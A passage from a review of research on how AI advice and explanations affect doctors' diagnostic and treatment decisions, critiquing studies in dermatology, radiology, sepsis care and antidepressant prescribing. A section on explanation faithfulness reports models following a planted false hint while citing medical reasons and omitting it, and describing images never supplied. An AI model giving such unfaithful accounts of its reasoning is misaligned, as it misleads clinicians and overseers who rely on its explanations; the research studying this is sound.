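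Participants counted as "deferential" if the AI was also right on every image they got right. After adjusting for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.04), and 7.3 points lower among those who knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005).

But the definition counts people as deferential if they were wrong on every image the AI got wrong, and people who are bad at the task will often do that without deferring. A physician who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance of getting two such images wrong (0.885 × 0.885) and a 69% chance of getting three wrong. Most physicians would therefore count as deferential even if they never looked at the advice. A lay person who is right 69.7% of the time has only a 9% chance of getting both such images wrong.

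A small difference in knowledge could therefore look like a difference in deference. If students were right 8% of the time without AI, 85% of them would get two such images wrong, and 78% would get three wrong. That alone would make the share counted as deferential about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, as large as the gap the researchers found. The student comparison fits the idea that experience protects against wrong advice, but it fits about equally well the simpler idea that physicians knew slightly more dermatology.

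The same problem also affects the study's conclusion that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. Without AI, deferential lay people were less accurate than other lay people (65.8% compared with 72.5%), and the gap was larger among physicians. Some of this gap follows from the definition of deference, because less accurate people are more likely to misjudge the images shown with wrong advice, regardless of that advice.

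#### Tests with more accuracy to lose

Wrong AI advice also seems to mislead specialists, who start from a higher accuracy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, 12 dermatologists distinguished melanomas from nevi with 65% accuracy alone and 73.6% with an AI. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 39% of the time (95% confidence interval 23% to 56%). The 2020 experiment by Tschandl and colleagues also found that faulty AI could mislead the whole range of clinicians, including experts.

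Neither result rules out that physicians defer less than lay people do. Researchers could test this by giving both groups the melanoma task, where physicians would start with many correct answers that they could abandon by deferring to the AI. In the existing comparison, the two groups received different written explanations as well as different tasks, because the study's researchers prompted GPT-4V to write the physicians' version for a reader with basic knowledge of dermatology.

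### Showing the AI's answer first

If people settle on the AI's answer before thinking about the image, they may find it hard to consider alternatives. Xu and colleagues tested this by comparing the two orders. In most formats, they found more deferential participants when the AI's answer came first. The average increase among lay people was 8.4 points. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in the group with written explanations.

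*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, presents this as a weak point in physicians' resistance to error. The evidence is thin, because the increase was not significant for any format in either group after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. It shrank to 12 points (p = 0.15) for physicians with written explanations and to almost zero for those with the prediction alone. These results also depend on the same flawed definition of deference, although the flaw matters less here because random assignment should make ability similar across the two orders.

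Final accuracy was similar in the two orders. Human-first lay people finished 0.5 points ahead of AI-first ones, and human-first physicians finished 2 points behind, but both differences could easily be chance. The final answers are not quite comparable, because AI-first participants could no longer see the advice when they gave theirs. For answers given while the advice was on the screen, the researchers estimated that the two orders were within one point of each other in both groups. Seeing the advice first could still have made people defer to it more, if the extra accuracy they gained when it was right cancelled out the extra accuracy they lost when it was wrong.

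The results are too weak to support Xu and colleagues' claim of "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, because neither accuracy nor deference differed significantly. The confidence interval for physicians' final accuracy runs from 9 points worse with human-first to 5 points better, so human-first could still meaningfully help or harm accuracy. A clinic adopting it would also have to find time for a separate first diagnosis of every patient.

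## Radiology: single diagnoses, ranked lists and step-by-step reasoning from language models

In the skin disease experiments, a classifier made each diagnosis and a language model then explained it. A language model can also do both in one reply, and the prompt affects whether it gives one diagnosis, several, or step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared how well these types of reply help radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*.

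The 101 participants were US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. They diagnosed the same 20 cases from the Image Challenge, a public collection of teaching cases run by the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a few sentences about the patient and one or two CT or MRI images. The Image Challenge is multiple choice, but the radiologists had to type a diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or to see one of three kinds of reply from GPT-4, which received both the images and the text. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

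### Three replies about one patient

One patient was a 59-year-old woman with pain and inflammation in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket, many masses in the liver, swollen lymph nodes and abnormal bone in the spine. Surgeons had removed the eye to relieve her symptoms and obtain tissue. The correct diagnosis was uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts in the pigmented layer of the eye. Spitzer and colleagues published all three replies.

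| Request to GPT-4 | Diagnosis | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| "Diagnose the patient." | Metastatic cancer, probably from the right eye and possibly a choroidal melanoma | Three sentences connecting the eye mass with the disease elsewhere |
| "Diagnose the patient by listing and explaining diagnoses." | Metastatic carcinoma, orbital lymphoma, orbital pseudotumour, orbital sarcoma, sarcoidosis | A short case for or against each, from "best fit" to "least likely" |
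| "Diagnose the patient and explain step-by-step." | Metastatic ocular melanoma | Six headed points and a conclusion |

The choroid is part of the uvea, so the single-diagnosis reply mentions the right answer as a possibility. The step-by-step reply gives it as the diagnosis, and the ranked list leaves it out.

The single-diagnosis replies averaged 63 words. Some had no explanation, and others had a brief one that mostly restated the case. The experiment compares long explanations with short or missing ones, so it can't fully isolate the effect of adding an explanation.

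Every finding that the three replies report from the woman's scans is already in the written description. The step-by-step reply has a point headed "Pathological Confirmation", although the description records that surgeons took tissue but not what it showed.

### Step-by-step replies did best, and the list did worst

| | One diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
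| Average length of reply (words) | 63 | 209 | 189 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first choice), 80% (any of five) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | +5.0 | +2.5 | +12.2* |
| Right diagnosis followed, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis followed, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis followed, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | – |
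| Wrong diagnosis followed, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

\* Statistically significant difference. For the list, "followed" means agreeing with its first diagnosis.

The gain of 12.2 percentage points is between two and three more correct diagnoses per radiologist. Step-by-step replies beat single diagnoses by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and ranked lists by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). Radiologists rated the three kinds of reply as similarly helpful despite these differences in accuracy.

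The list did badly even though it contained the right diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases, ranked first in 13 and second in three. The step-by-step replies were also right in 16 cases. When the list's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for wrong single diagnoses.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. This may have happened in the four cases where the right diagnosis was missing, such as the woman with the eye melanoma. But in the three cases where it was listed second, the radiologists could see it, so the more likely problem was that they trusted the order. They had little reason to, because GPT-4 doesn't calculate a probability for each diagnosis before ranking them.

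The gap in following wrong advice may also be smaller than it looks, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format. Its first choice was wrong in seven cases when it gave a list, five when it gave a single diagnosis and four when it reasoned step by step. Radiologists might have made some of the list's extra mistakes on their own. Metastatic carcinoma, for example, is a natural guess for a patient with masses in her liver and spine. It's impossible to tell from this experiment, because nobody recorded the radiologists' answers before showing them the advice.

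### How much of the gain came from the format?

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors. The comparison with ranked lists fits this conclusion, but the comparison with single diagnoses does not. Radiologists followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses in step-by-step replies and 25% to 31% of the wrong single diagnoses.

They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step explanation was incorrect (94.0%) than when it was correct (90.8%). If they had based their decisions on checking the reasoning, we would expect them to follow the diagnosis less often when the reasoning was incorrect.

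The advantage over single diagnoses therefore seems to come from cases where GPT-4 was correct. Of the 20 cases, it was correct in 16 with the step-by-step request and 15 with the plain one. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it still affected the radiologists. They followed about 90% of correct diagnoses, so one more correct diagnosis could raise their accuracy by up to 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.2-point advantage. They also followed correct diagnoses somewhat more often when the reply was step-by-step.

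In one of two attempts to separate the effect of the format from that of the advice's accuracy, the researchers adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step replies as with single diagnoses (p = 0.016), which is the best evidence that the format itself helped.

The other method kept only the cases where the diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three. Radiologists' accuracy in these cases was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with single diagnoses, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with step-by-step replies, and the step-by-step format had no significant effect. Judging by these percentages, probably only eight cases remained. GPT-4 was probably right in all eight, because radiologists often followed the list's first choice when it was wrong and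 would be unlikely to score 96% otherwise. The check therefore suggests that a list works about as well as step-by-step reasoning when the advice is right, but it can't show which format is better when the advice is wrong.

Other adjustments make the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over single diagnoses less certain. It shrank from 7.2 to 2.5 points when the researchers adjusted for the time radiologists took, the length of their answers and the length of the model's replies. This may understate the advantage, because step-by-step replies are necessarily longer than single diagnoses, so adjusting for length removes part of the format's effect.

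A further analysis adjusted for experience, computer skills and similar characteristics. The paper reports that the step-by-step format's advantage over single diagnoses was then 7.0 points and no longer significant (p = 0.081), and that its advantage over the list was only 3.9 points. These numbers may be mislabelled, because the paper also gives the 7.0 and its p-value for a comparison with the group without AI. In the same analysis, step-by-step replies were 15.1 points ahead of no AI. If they were only 3.9 points ahead of the list, the list must have been 11.2 points ahead of no AI, compared with only 2.5 before the adjustment. More likely, 7.0 and 3.9 are the gains of single diagnoses and the list over no AI. The step-by-step format would then be about 8 points ahead of single diagnoses and 11 ahead of the list, so this adjustment wouldn't have weakened its advantage.

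A format could also look better because the radiologists assigned to it happened to be slightly more skilled. Each group had 23 to 30 radiologists, and the study did not measure how well each one diagnosed alone. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future studies show each person more than one format.

GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. Radiologists who saw its step-by-step replies would have scored 80% if they had always copied its diagnosis. They rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses, but because they scored below 80%, they must have found the right answer in fewer than four in ten of the cases that GPT-4 got wrong. As in the skin disease experiment, those who rejected a wrong diagnosis often chose another wrong one.

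### Harder cases and specialists

Spitzer and colleagues split the cases into the ten that the group without AI found easier and the ten it found harder. In both halves, radiologists with step-by-step replies tended to do better than those with the list or no AI. This split exaggerates the benefit of AI on hard cases, because some cases count as hard partly because the unaided group had bad luck on them, and any other group will probably do better on those. The comparison between AI formats doesn't have this problem.

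The 57 participants who practised general radiology did significantly better with step-by-step replies than with the list (p = 0.011), but the advantage over single diagnoses narrowly missed significance (p = 0.0504). Another analysis covered 66 participants with a subspecialty, such as brain or abdominal imaging, and counted only cases in their own field. Compared with no AI, these specialists gained a significant 13.0 points with step-by-step replies, and a non-significant 7.9 with single diagnoses and 3.7 with the list.

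The formats therefore ranked the same way even when specialists worked in their own field. The results can't show whether specialists benefit more or less than generalists, because participants could choose several specialties and many belonged to both groups.

### Would a current model change the result?

The researchers ran the experiment in late 2025 with a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, and newer models are more accurate on this kind of case. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested several models on 743 multiple-choice questions based on *New England Journal of Medicine* image cases. GPT-4o, a later model in the GPT-4 family, answered 66.9% correctly, and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, answered 80.9% correctly.

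The best format could change as models become more accurate. If a model nearly always ranked the right diagnosis first, its list would rarely mislead someone who trusts the order, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest that lists may suit such models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning may also stop improving the model's answers. On about 100 questions from two sets, Gu and colleagues found that it lowered the accuracy of every model they tested except the small o4-mini.

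The scores also overstate how well the models read scans. When Gu and colleagues removed the images, GPT-5 still answered 67.6% of the questions correctly. They also selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 got 37.7% of these right with no image, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Some of the cases are public, so GPT-5 may have learned the answers in training.

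AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues in Seoul, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, that gives some idea of the effect of better-written explanations. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions and written reasons from GPT-5, and the researchers scored the quality of the reasons.

Higher-quality reasons made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (1.71). For a 61-year-old man with diabetes and a cough, the model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a fungal infection, and pointed to a ring-shaped pattern in the lung. Three of five readers were wrong at first, but all five ended up with the right diagnosis. For a woman with a lump on her chest wall, the model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma. Its reasons scored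 4 out of 5, and four of five readers accepted the suggestion.

Good and bad reasons were not assigned at random, so differences between the cases may explain part of this pattern. A wrong diagnosis that fits most of the findings is easy to justify, but it is also tempting without any justification. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that better explanations from newer models will help people catch errors.

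The quality of the advice may also depend on who asks for it. In Seoul, GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases when given radiologists' descriptions of the images, while GPT-4o was right in 27% when given the images themselves. The descriptions probably account for much of this gap, but the models also differed. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* reports that, in brain imaging, a language model was more accurate when more experienced readers supplied its input.

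Current models still make mistakes that are hard to notice from the text. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave 32 real cases to seven leading models and had physicians grade the 224 answers. The models tended to stop at the first abnormality in an image, and their wrong answers were fluent and expressed no uncertainty. Each case contained a feature known to mislead AI, so the results don't show how common these errors are in ordinary work.

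### Why the reasons may not explain the answer

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token using the probability

P(wₜ | case, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the next token and w₁ to wₜ₋₁ are the tokens written so far. Reasoning can therefore influence a diagnosis that comes later in the reply but not one that has already appeared. In the published step-by-step reply about the woman with the eye melanoma, the diagnosis is in the first sentence and all six points come after it. Those points can't have led GPT-4 to the diagnosis. At most, they are reasons that fit it.

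When a model writes its reasons before its answer, those reasons can affect the answer, but they may not. The case description may already have made one answer very likely because of factors the model never writes down. Researchers can't find these factors by reading the text, so they change the input and see how this affects the answer and the explanation.

#### Adding a false hint

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added a line telling the model that a wrong option was correct, then searched the explanations for any mention of this hint.

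| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a hint | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct with a wrong hint | 27% | 17% | 15% |
| Chose the hinted wrong answer | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanation mentioned the hint | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

The models had answered nearly all of the same questions correctly without the hint, so the hint clearly caused most of the wrong answers. Yet two of the three models almost always gave medical reasons instead of mentioning the hint. The search may have missed some subtle mentions, but manual checks of a sample found none.

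The hint was blunt, and models trained to follow instructions may have treated it as an instruction, so a gentler hint might have changed fewer answers. But doctors do pass on their suspicions. If a doctor adds "probably pneumonia" to a request for advice, and the model replies "pneumonia" and cites the cough, the fever and a shadow on the X-ray, the doctor may take this as a second opinion when the model is partly repeating the doctor's own guess.

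#### Removing the stated reasons

Researchers can also delete the evidence a model cited and ask the question again. Afolabi and colleagues had each model support every step of its reasoning with an exact quotation from the question, then blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six other models and 150 questions. Each model named five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one by one. Their score is the share of removals that changed the answer:

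score = |{c ∈ C : A(q without c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

C is the set of concepts the model cited, q is the question and A is the model's answer. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer when the researchers removed the heart defect from the question, but not when they removed the jaw and palate findings. Three of the five concepts it cited passed the test, for a score of 0.6. The average score across all models and questions was 0.233.

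The other 77% of cited concepts may still have played a part. Suppose a patient has crushing chest pain, a typical heart tracing and a raised blood marker of heart damage. A good doctor would diagnose a heart attack from all three, but would still diagnose it if any one were missing, so the doctor's honest explanation would score zero on this measure. Overlapping clues may also explain why correct answers scored lower (0.212) than incorrect ones (0.398), since easy questions often contain several clues that point to the same answer. Bolla and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts.

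A changed answer also doesn't prove that the concept mattered. When Bolla and colleagues reworded whole questions without changing their meaning, the models' answers changed about 22% of the time on average, almost as often as when a cited concept was missing. In the newborn's case, the two "causal" concepts other than the heart defect were DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands. Neither appears among the findings in the published summary of the question, so it isn't clear what the researchers removed.

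*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how much each concept affects a model's answer with how much the model's explanation implies it does. The score works like a correlation, so 1 would be a perfect match. On medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, with a 90% credible interval from 0.18 to 0.77. The newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower, so more capable models don't necessarily give more faithful explanations.

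The hint test is the most convincing of the three because the researchers knew what had changed the answer and could see that the explanation left it out. But all three tests used exam-style text questions, and explanations of scans can go wrong in another way.

#### Describing images that aren't there

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked leading models questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models described details of the missing images without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing scans, heart tracings and skin photographs, it named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported a normal result or the lack of an image.

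They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It answered new questions from the same set more accurately than radiologists did, by picking up patterns in the wording, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from genuine ones. A sentence such as "the scan shows a well-defined nodule" is therefore not evidence that a model used the scan.

A radiologist can still look for the nodule, but finding it doesn't show that the model's diagnosis depended on it. The same was true of the named features in the skin melanoma studies. In the eye melanoma case, a radiologist could have confirmed the mass, the liver disease and the years of blindness from the written description alone, without learning whether GPT-4 had used the scan.

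## Intensive care and prescribing: explanations of treatment advice

In most of the diagnosis experiments, researchers knew what each patient had and could mark every answer right or wrong. Treatment advice is harder to mark. Much of the research on it concerns sepsis, in which blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little of either can starve the organs of blood and too much can do serious harm, but nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient.

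In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues asked critical care physicians to choose among 14 to 16 treatment plans for patients with complicated sepsis. Without AI, the physicians as a group chose an average of 7.7 different plans for the same patient. A panel of five specialists gave its top rating to as many as four plans for one patient. The patient's outcome may not show whether a decision was good either, because patients with sepsis can do badly even after the best decisions, as *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) points out. Outcomes can also come late. For example, an antidepressant may take 4 to 12 weeks to show an effect, according to *AI-assisted prediction of differential response to antidepressant classes using electronic health records*.

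Errors also vary in how much harm they do. An extra 50 ml of fluid an hour may make no difference to a patient, but several times the right dose of a vasopressor can kill. The number of errors is therefore a poor measure of safety unless researchers also record how large the errors were.

### Explaining a risk and justifying a drug

A risk model predicts what will happen to a patient under the care that such patients usually get. To justify a drug, a doctor needs to know how the patient would fare with it and without it:

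effect = P(death | do(drug), x) − P(death | do(no drug), x)

Here x is everything recorded about the patient, and "do" again means that somebody sets the treatment.

The AI in Sivaraman and colleagues' study finds 100 similar earlier cases, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 of the 100 patients were moderately ill and 40 severely ill, a difference the records don't show, and that doctors mostly reserved one drug for the severely ill.

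| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | 1 of 10 died | 5 of 50 died |
| Severely ill | 12 of 30 died | 5 of 10 died |
| All patients | 13 of 40 died (33%) | 10 of 60 died (17%) |

The drug cuts the death rate among the severely ill from 50% to 40% and makes no difference to the others. If all 100 patients received it, 22 would die, compared with 26 if none received it. But the AI has data from only the bottom row, so it advises against the drug. This advice would still be wrong even if an explanation showed the 100 similar patients and both percentages, and described the model's reasoning perfectly.

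Developers can reduce this problem by using old records to imitate a clinical trial. *Validation of Machine Learning-Based Individualized Treatment for Depressive Disorder* did so with an insurance database and estimated that the antidepressants its model chose would fail 8–18% less often than usual or randomly chosen treatment. But this method can adjust only for recorded differences between patients, while a randomised trial also balances unrecorded ones, on average.

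An alert that a patient is getting worse needs less justification than treatment advice, because staff only have to go and check on the patient. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses about a tool that warns staff up to eight hours before a patient's vital signs trigger the hospital's existing alarm. They looked at two patient cases, each with explanations from two methods. For one patient, the first method ranked the vital sign that triggered the alarm as the top factor, while the second did not include it among its three factors.

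The disagreement didn't worry the interviewees much, as long as the alert itself was accurate, because they would assess the patient anyway. However, the researchers showed them only correct alerts, and people may be less forgiving of a confusing explanation when they don't know whether the alert is right. One senior doctor would trust such a tool to list which patients to see first, but not to recommend "what dose of drug to use".

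Staff may also do nothing after an alert. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a survey about 362 sepsis alerts. In that survey, 30% of nurses but only 9% of other clinicians reported that an alert had changed care.

### Dosing advice with and without an explanation

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested dosing advice on 86 intensive care doctors. The advice came from the AI Clinician, a system trained on the records of 17,083 patients with sepsis. It uses reinforcement learning, a method that learns which actions lead to the best results over time. Every four hours, the system assigns the patient to one of 750 groups, called states, and looks for the dose with the highest Q-value:

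Q(s, a) = expected total of future rewards after giving dose a to a patient in state s

Rewards are points that the developers assign to good outcomes, such as survival.

Each doctor prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients, the first four for practice. For the other 12, the doctor saw either the patient's record alone or the record with one of three additions: the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation. Every doctor worked under all four conditions, with different patients in each. The table shows how far the average prescription for a patient moved from the average with the record alone.

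| Added to the record | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90* | 0.05* |
| AI's doses and explanation | 85* | 0.05* |

\* Statistically significant difference from the record alone.

Seeing the AI's doses changed what doctors prescribed, and adding an explanation made no appreciable further difference. The changes are probably smaller than they look, because the researchers counted both increases and decreases in dose as positive. With only about 11 doctors per patient in each condition, ordinary disagreement between doctors would produce some change even if the AI had no effect. The experiment can't show whether the new doses were better.

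The explanation was unlikely to justify the dose. It listed the five features on which the patient was closest to the average for their state, such as a typical heart rate or lactate level. From this, a doctor could learn why the AI put the patient in that state, but not why patients in that state should get a particular dose. The list also left out the features on which the patient was unusual, which are the best clues that the advice might not fit.

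Doctors rated the explanations at only about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and the ratings didn't correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations. The result is weak evidence against relying on preference ratings, because the explanations had hardly any average effect for the ratings to reflect, and a doctor whose dose matched the AI's might have chosen that dose anyway. When asked what evidence would matter for using such a system, the doctors rated randomised trials above observational studies (3.3 compared with 3.0 out of 5).

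Some doctors complained that the listed features made no physiological sense. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tackle this problem by building medical rules into the explanation. Their method extends Shapley values to pairs of inputs, so it can show that two factors matter together. It chooses the contributions that minimise:

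mismatch with the model's output + Σ λₖ × (penalty for breaking medical rule k)

The rules come from guidelines and from three specialists, who reviewed explanations until the explanations agreed with medical common sense. A larger λₖ makes the explanation follow rule k more closely but may make it describe the model less accurately, and it doesn't change the recommended dose. For example, if the model raised a patient's insulin because a test result was missing, a rule against such reasons could remove the warning sign from the explanation without correcting the bad dose. With the system's help, senior clinicians became more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

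### Four explanations at a simulated bedside

The AI Clinician researchers reported a more realistic experiment in two papers. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where doctors looked, and *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports what the doctors decided.

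The 38 doctors entered a mock intensive care room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each assessed six patients with sepsis and told the nurse how much fluid and noradrenaline (a vasopressor) to give over the next hour. A large screen then showed an AI's recommended doses, and the doctor could change the prescription. The researchers had made up the recommendations so that four were safe and two were dangerous, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure.

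Every recommendation came with four explanations, one in each corner of the screen:

- a sentence about how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, based on Q-values
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five most important features
- the three past patients who had most influenced the AI's training

The Q-value and mortality explanations come closer to justifying the dose than a list of features does, because they describe its predicted consequences. But these predictions come from the same model, so if it is wrong about the dose, it will probably be wrong about the consequences too.

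The researchers asked doctors whether they would stop the AI's recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. Doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes cases where the doctor asked for a senior or second opinion.

Festor and colleagues got usable eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors. These doctors fixated on the AI screen significantly more when the advice was unsafe, an average of 962 times compared with 704 when it was safe. They did not fixate significantly more on each explanation (about 94 times compared with 75), or look back at the monitor or chart significantly more after seeing unsafe advice. Most doctors may have recognised an absurd dose on sight.

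Nagendran and colleagues say there was no clear sign that explanations protected doctors from unsafe advice. That is fair, but the experiment couldn't show that explanations don't protect them. The published intervals allow for anything from about 4 fewer fixations per explanation to 42 more when the advice was unsafe, so attention to the explanations could have risen as steeply as attention to the whole screen. As in the melanoma study, fixations also don't measure how people interpreted what they saw.

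A bigger problem is that the explanations for a patient were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they couldn't help a doctor tell a dangerous dose from a sensible one. Because every doctor saw all four explanations, we also can't tell whether doctors would have stopped fewer unsafe recommendations without them.

Doctors rated the explanations 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but when asked separately about the past patients, they gave them 1.4. None of the ratings correlated with how much doctors looked at the explanation.

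The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, but this measure does not show how much the dose changed. If a doctor plans a vasopressor dose of 0.10 and always moves a fifth of the way towards the AI's, safe advice of 0.15 changes the dose by 0.01 and unsafe advice of 0.50 changes it by 0.08. The weight of advice is 0.2 in both cases. The actual average changes in vasopressor dose in the experiment were also 0.01 after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice, so doctors can reject a dangerous recommendation and still move towards it. Fluid doses changed less after unsafe advice, by 40 ml per hour compared with 80 after safe advice.

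### Wrong advice about antidepressants

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) directly compared explanations of right and wrong advice. In the study, 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had scored 24 drugs for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choice, and a clinician's accuracy was the average score of the drugs chosen. This treats the specialists' consensus as the right answer, which is reasonable but uncertain because only about 42–53% of patients respond under current prescribing, according to *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*.

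Each clinician made five choices without help and 12 with a simulated AI, which was wrong a third of the time. The AI's recommendation appeared alone or with one of three explanations. The first was a placebo, which stated only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. The second listed four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction. The third gave prescribing rules written by experts, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

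| Shown with the recommendation | Accuracy, right advice | Accuracy, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient features | 0.397 | 0.262* |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

\* Significantly below the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 0.357.

Clinicians made their worst choices when wrong advice came with a list of patient features. Their score fell from 0.357 with no advice to 0.262, and this was the only combination significantly worse than no advice. More than half of that drop also appeared when wrong advice came with no explanation (0.298), and the difference between 0.298 and 0.262 was not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that wrong advice did harm and that explanations didn't prevent it, but it gives only a hint that the features made matters worse. Researchers nevertheless often cite the result as evidence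 that explanations increase over-reliance.

The prescribing rules did best when the advice was wrong, although this difference could also be due to chance. A plausible reason is that the rules are about the drugs. One of the wrong recommendations was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, but guidelines recommend other drugs over it for such patients. A clinician wouldn't learn this from a list of features that led the model to choose venlafaxine, whereas a rule about when to avoid the drug could include it.

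Clinicians also ignored most of the correct recommendations. Following one always scored 1, so an average score below 0.4 means they followed fewer than four in ten. They rated the advice as about equally helpful with every type of explanation.

### One recommendation or several options

Showing several options instead of a single answer might help doctors think more independently. Sivaraman and colleagues tested this on 228 physicians with an AI that gave poor advice on many of the chosen cases. They randomly assigned each physician to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also treated one patient without AI. They called a choice "optimal" if the specialist panel had given it the top rating.

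| | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

A single recommendation led to significantly better choices than a list of options to avoid, but no format led to significantly better or worse choices than having no AI. The physicians' choices were much better than the recommendation they were shown, partly because they adapted it. They tended to accept the AI's plan for fluid and adjust its plan for vasopressors. Recording only whether doctors followed the advice would not capture these adjustments.

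Several physicians wrote that a recommendation they disagreed with had made them reconsider the patient. Those who were shown options to consider complained of confusion more often, and one found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". These comments come from only a few people, but they suggest that extra information about the AI's options can distract physicians from the patient.

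### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians learned immediately what happened to their patients, unlike the doctors in the experiments so far. In two experiments, 105 and 118 physicians each saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not very sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

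The labels were meaningless and made no difference to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating is the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
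|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Useful drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

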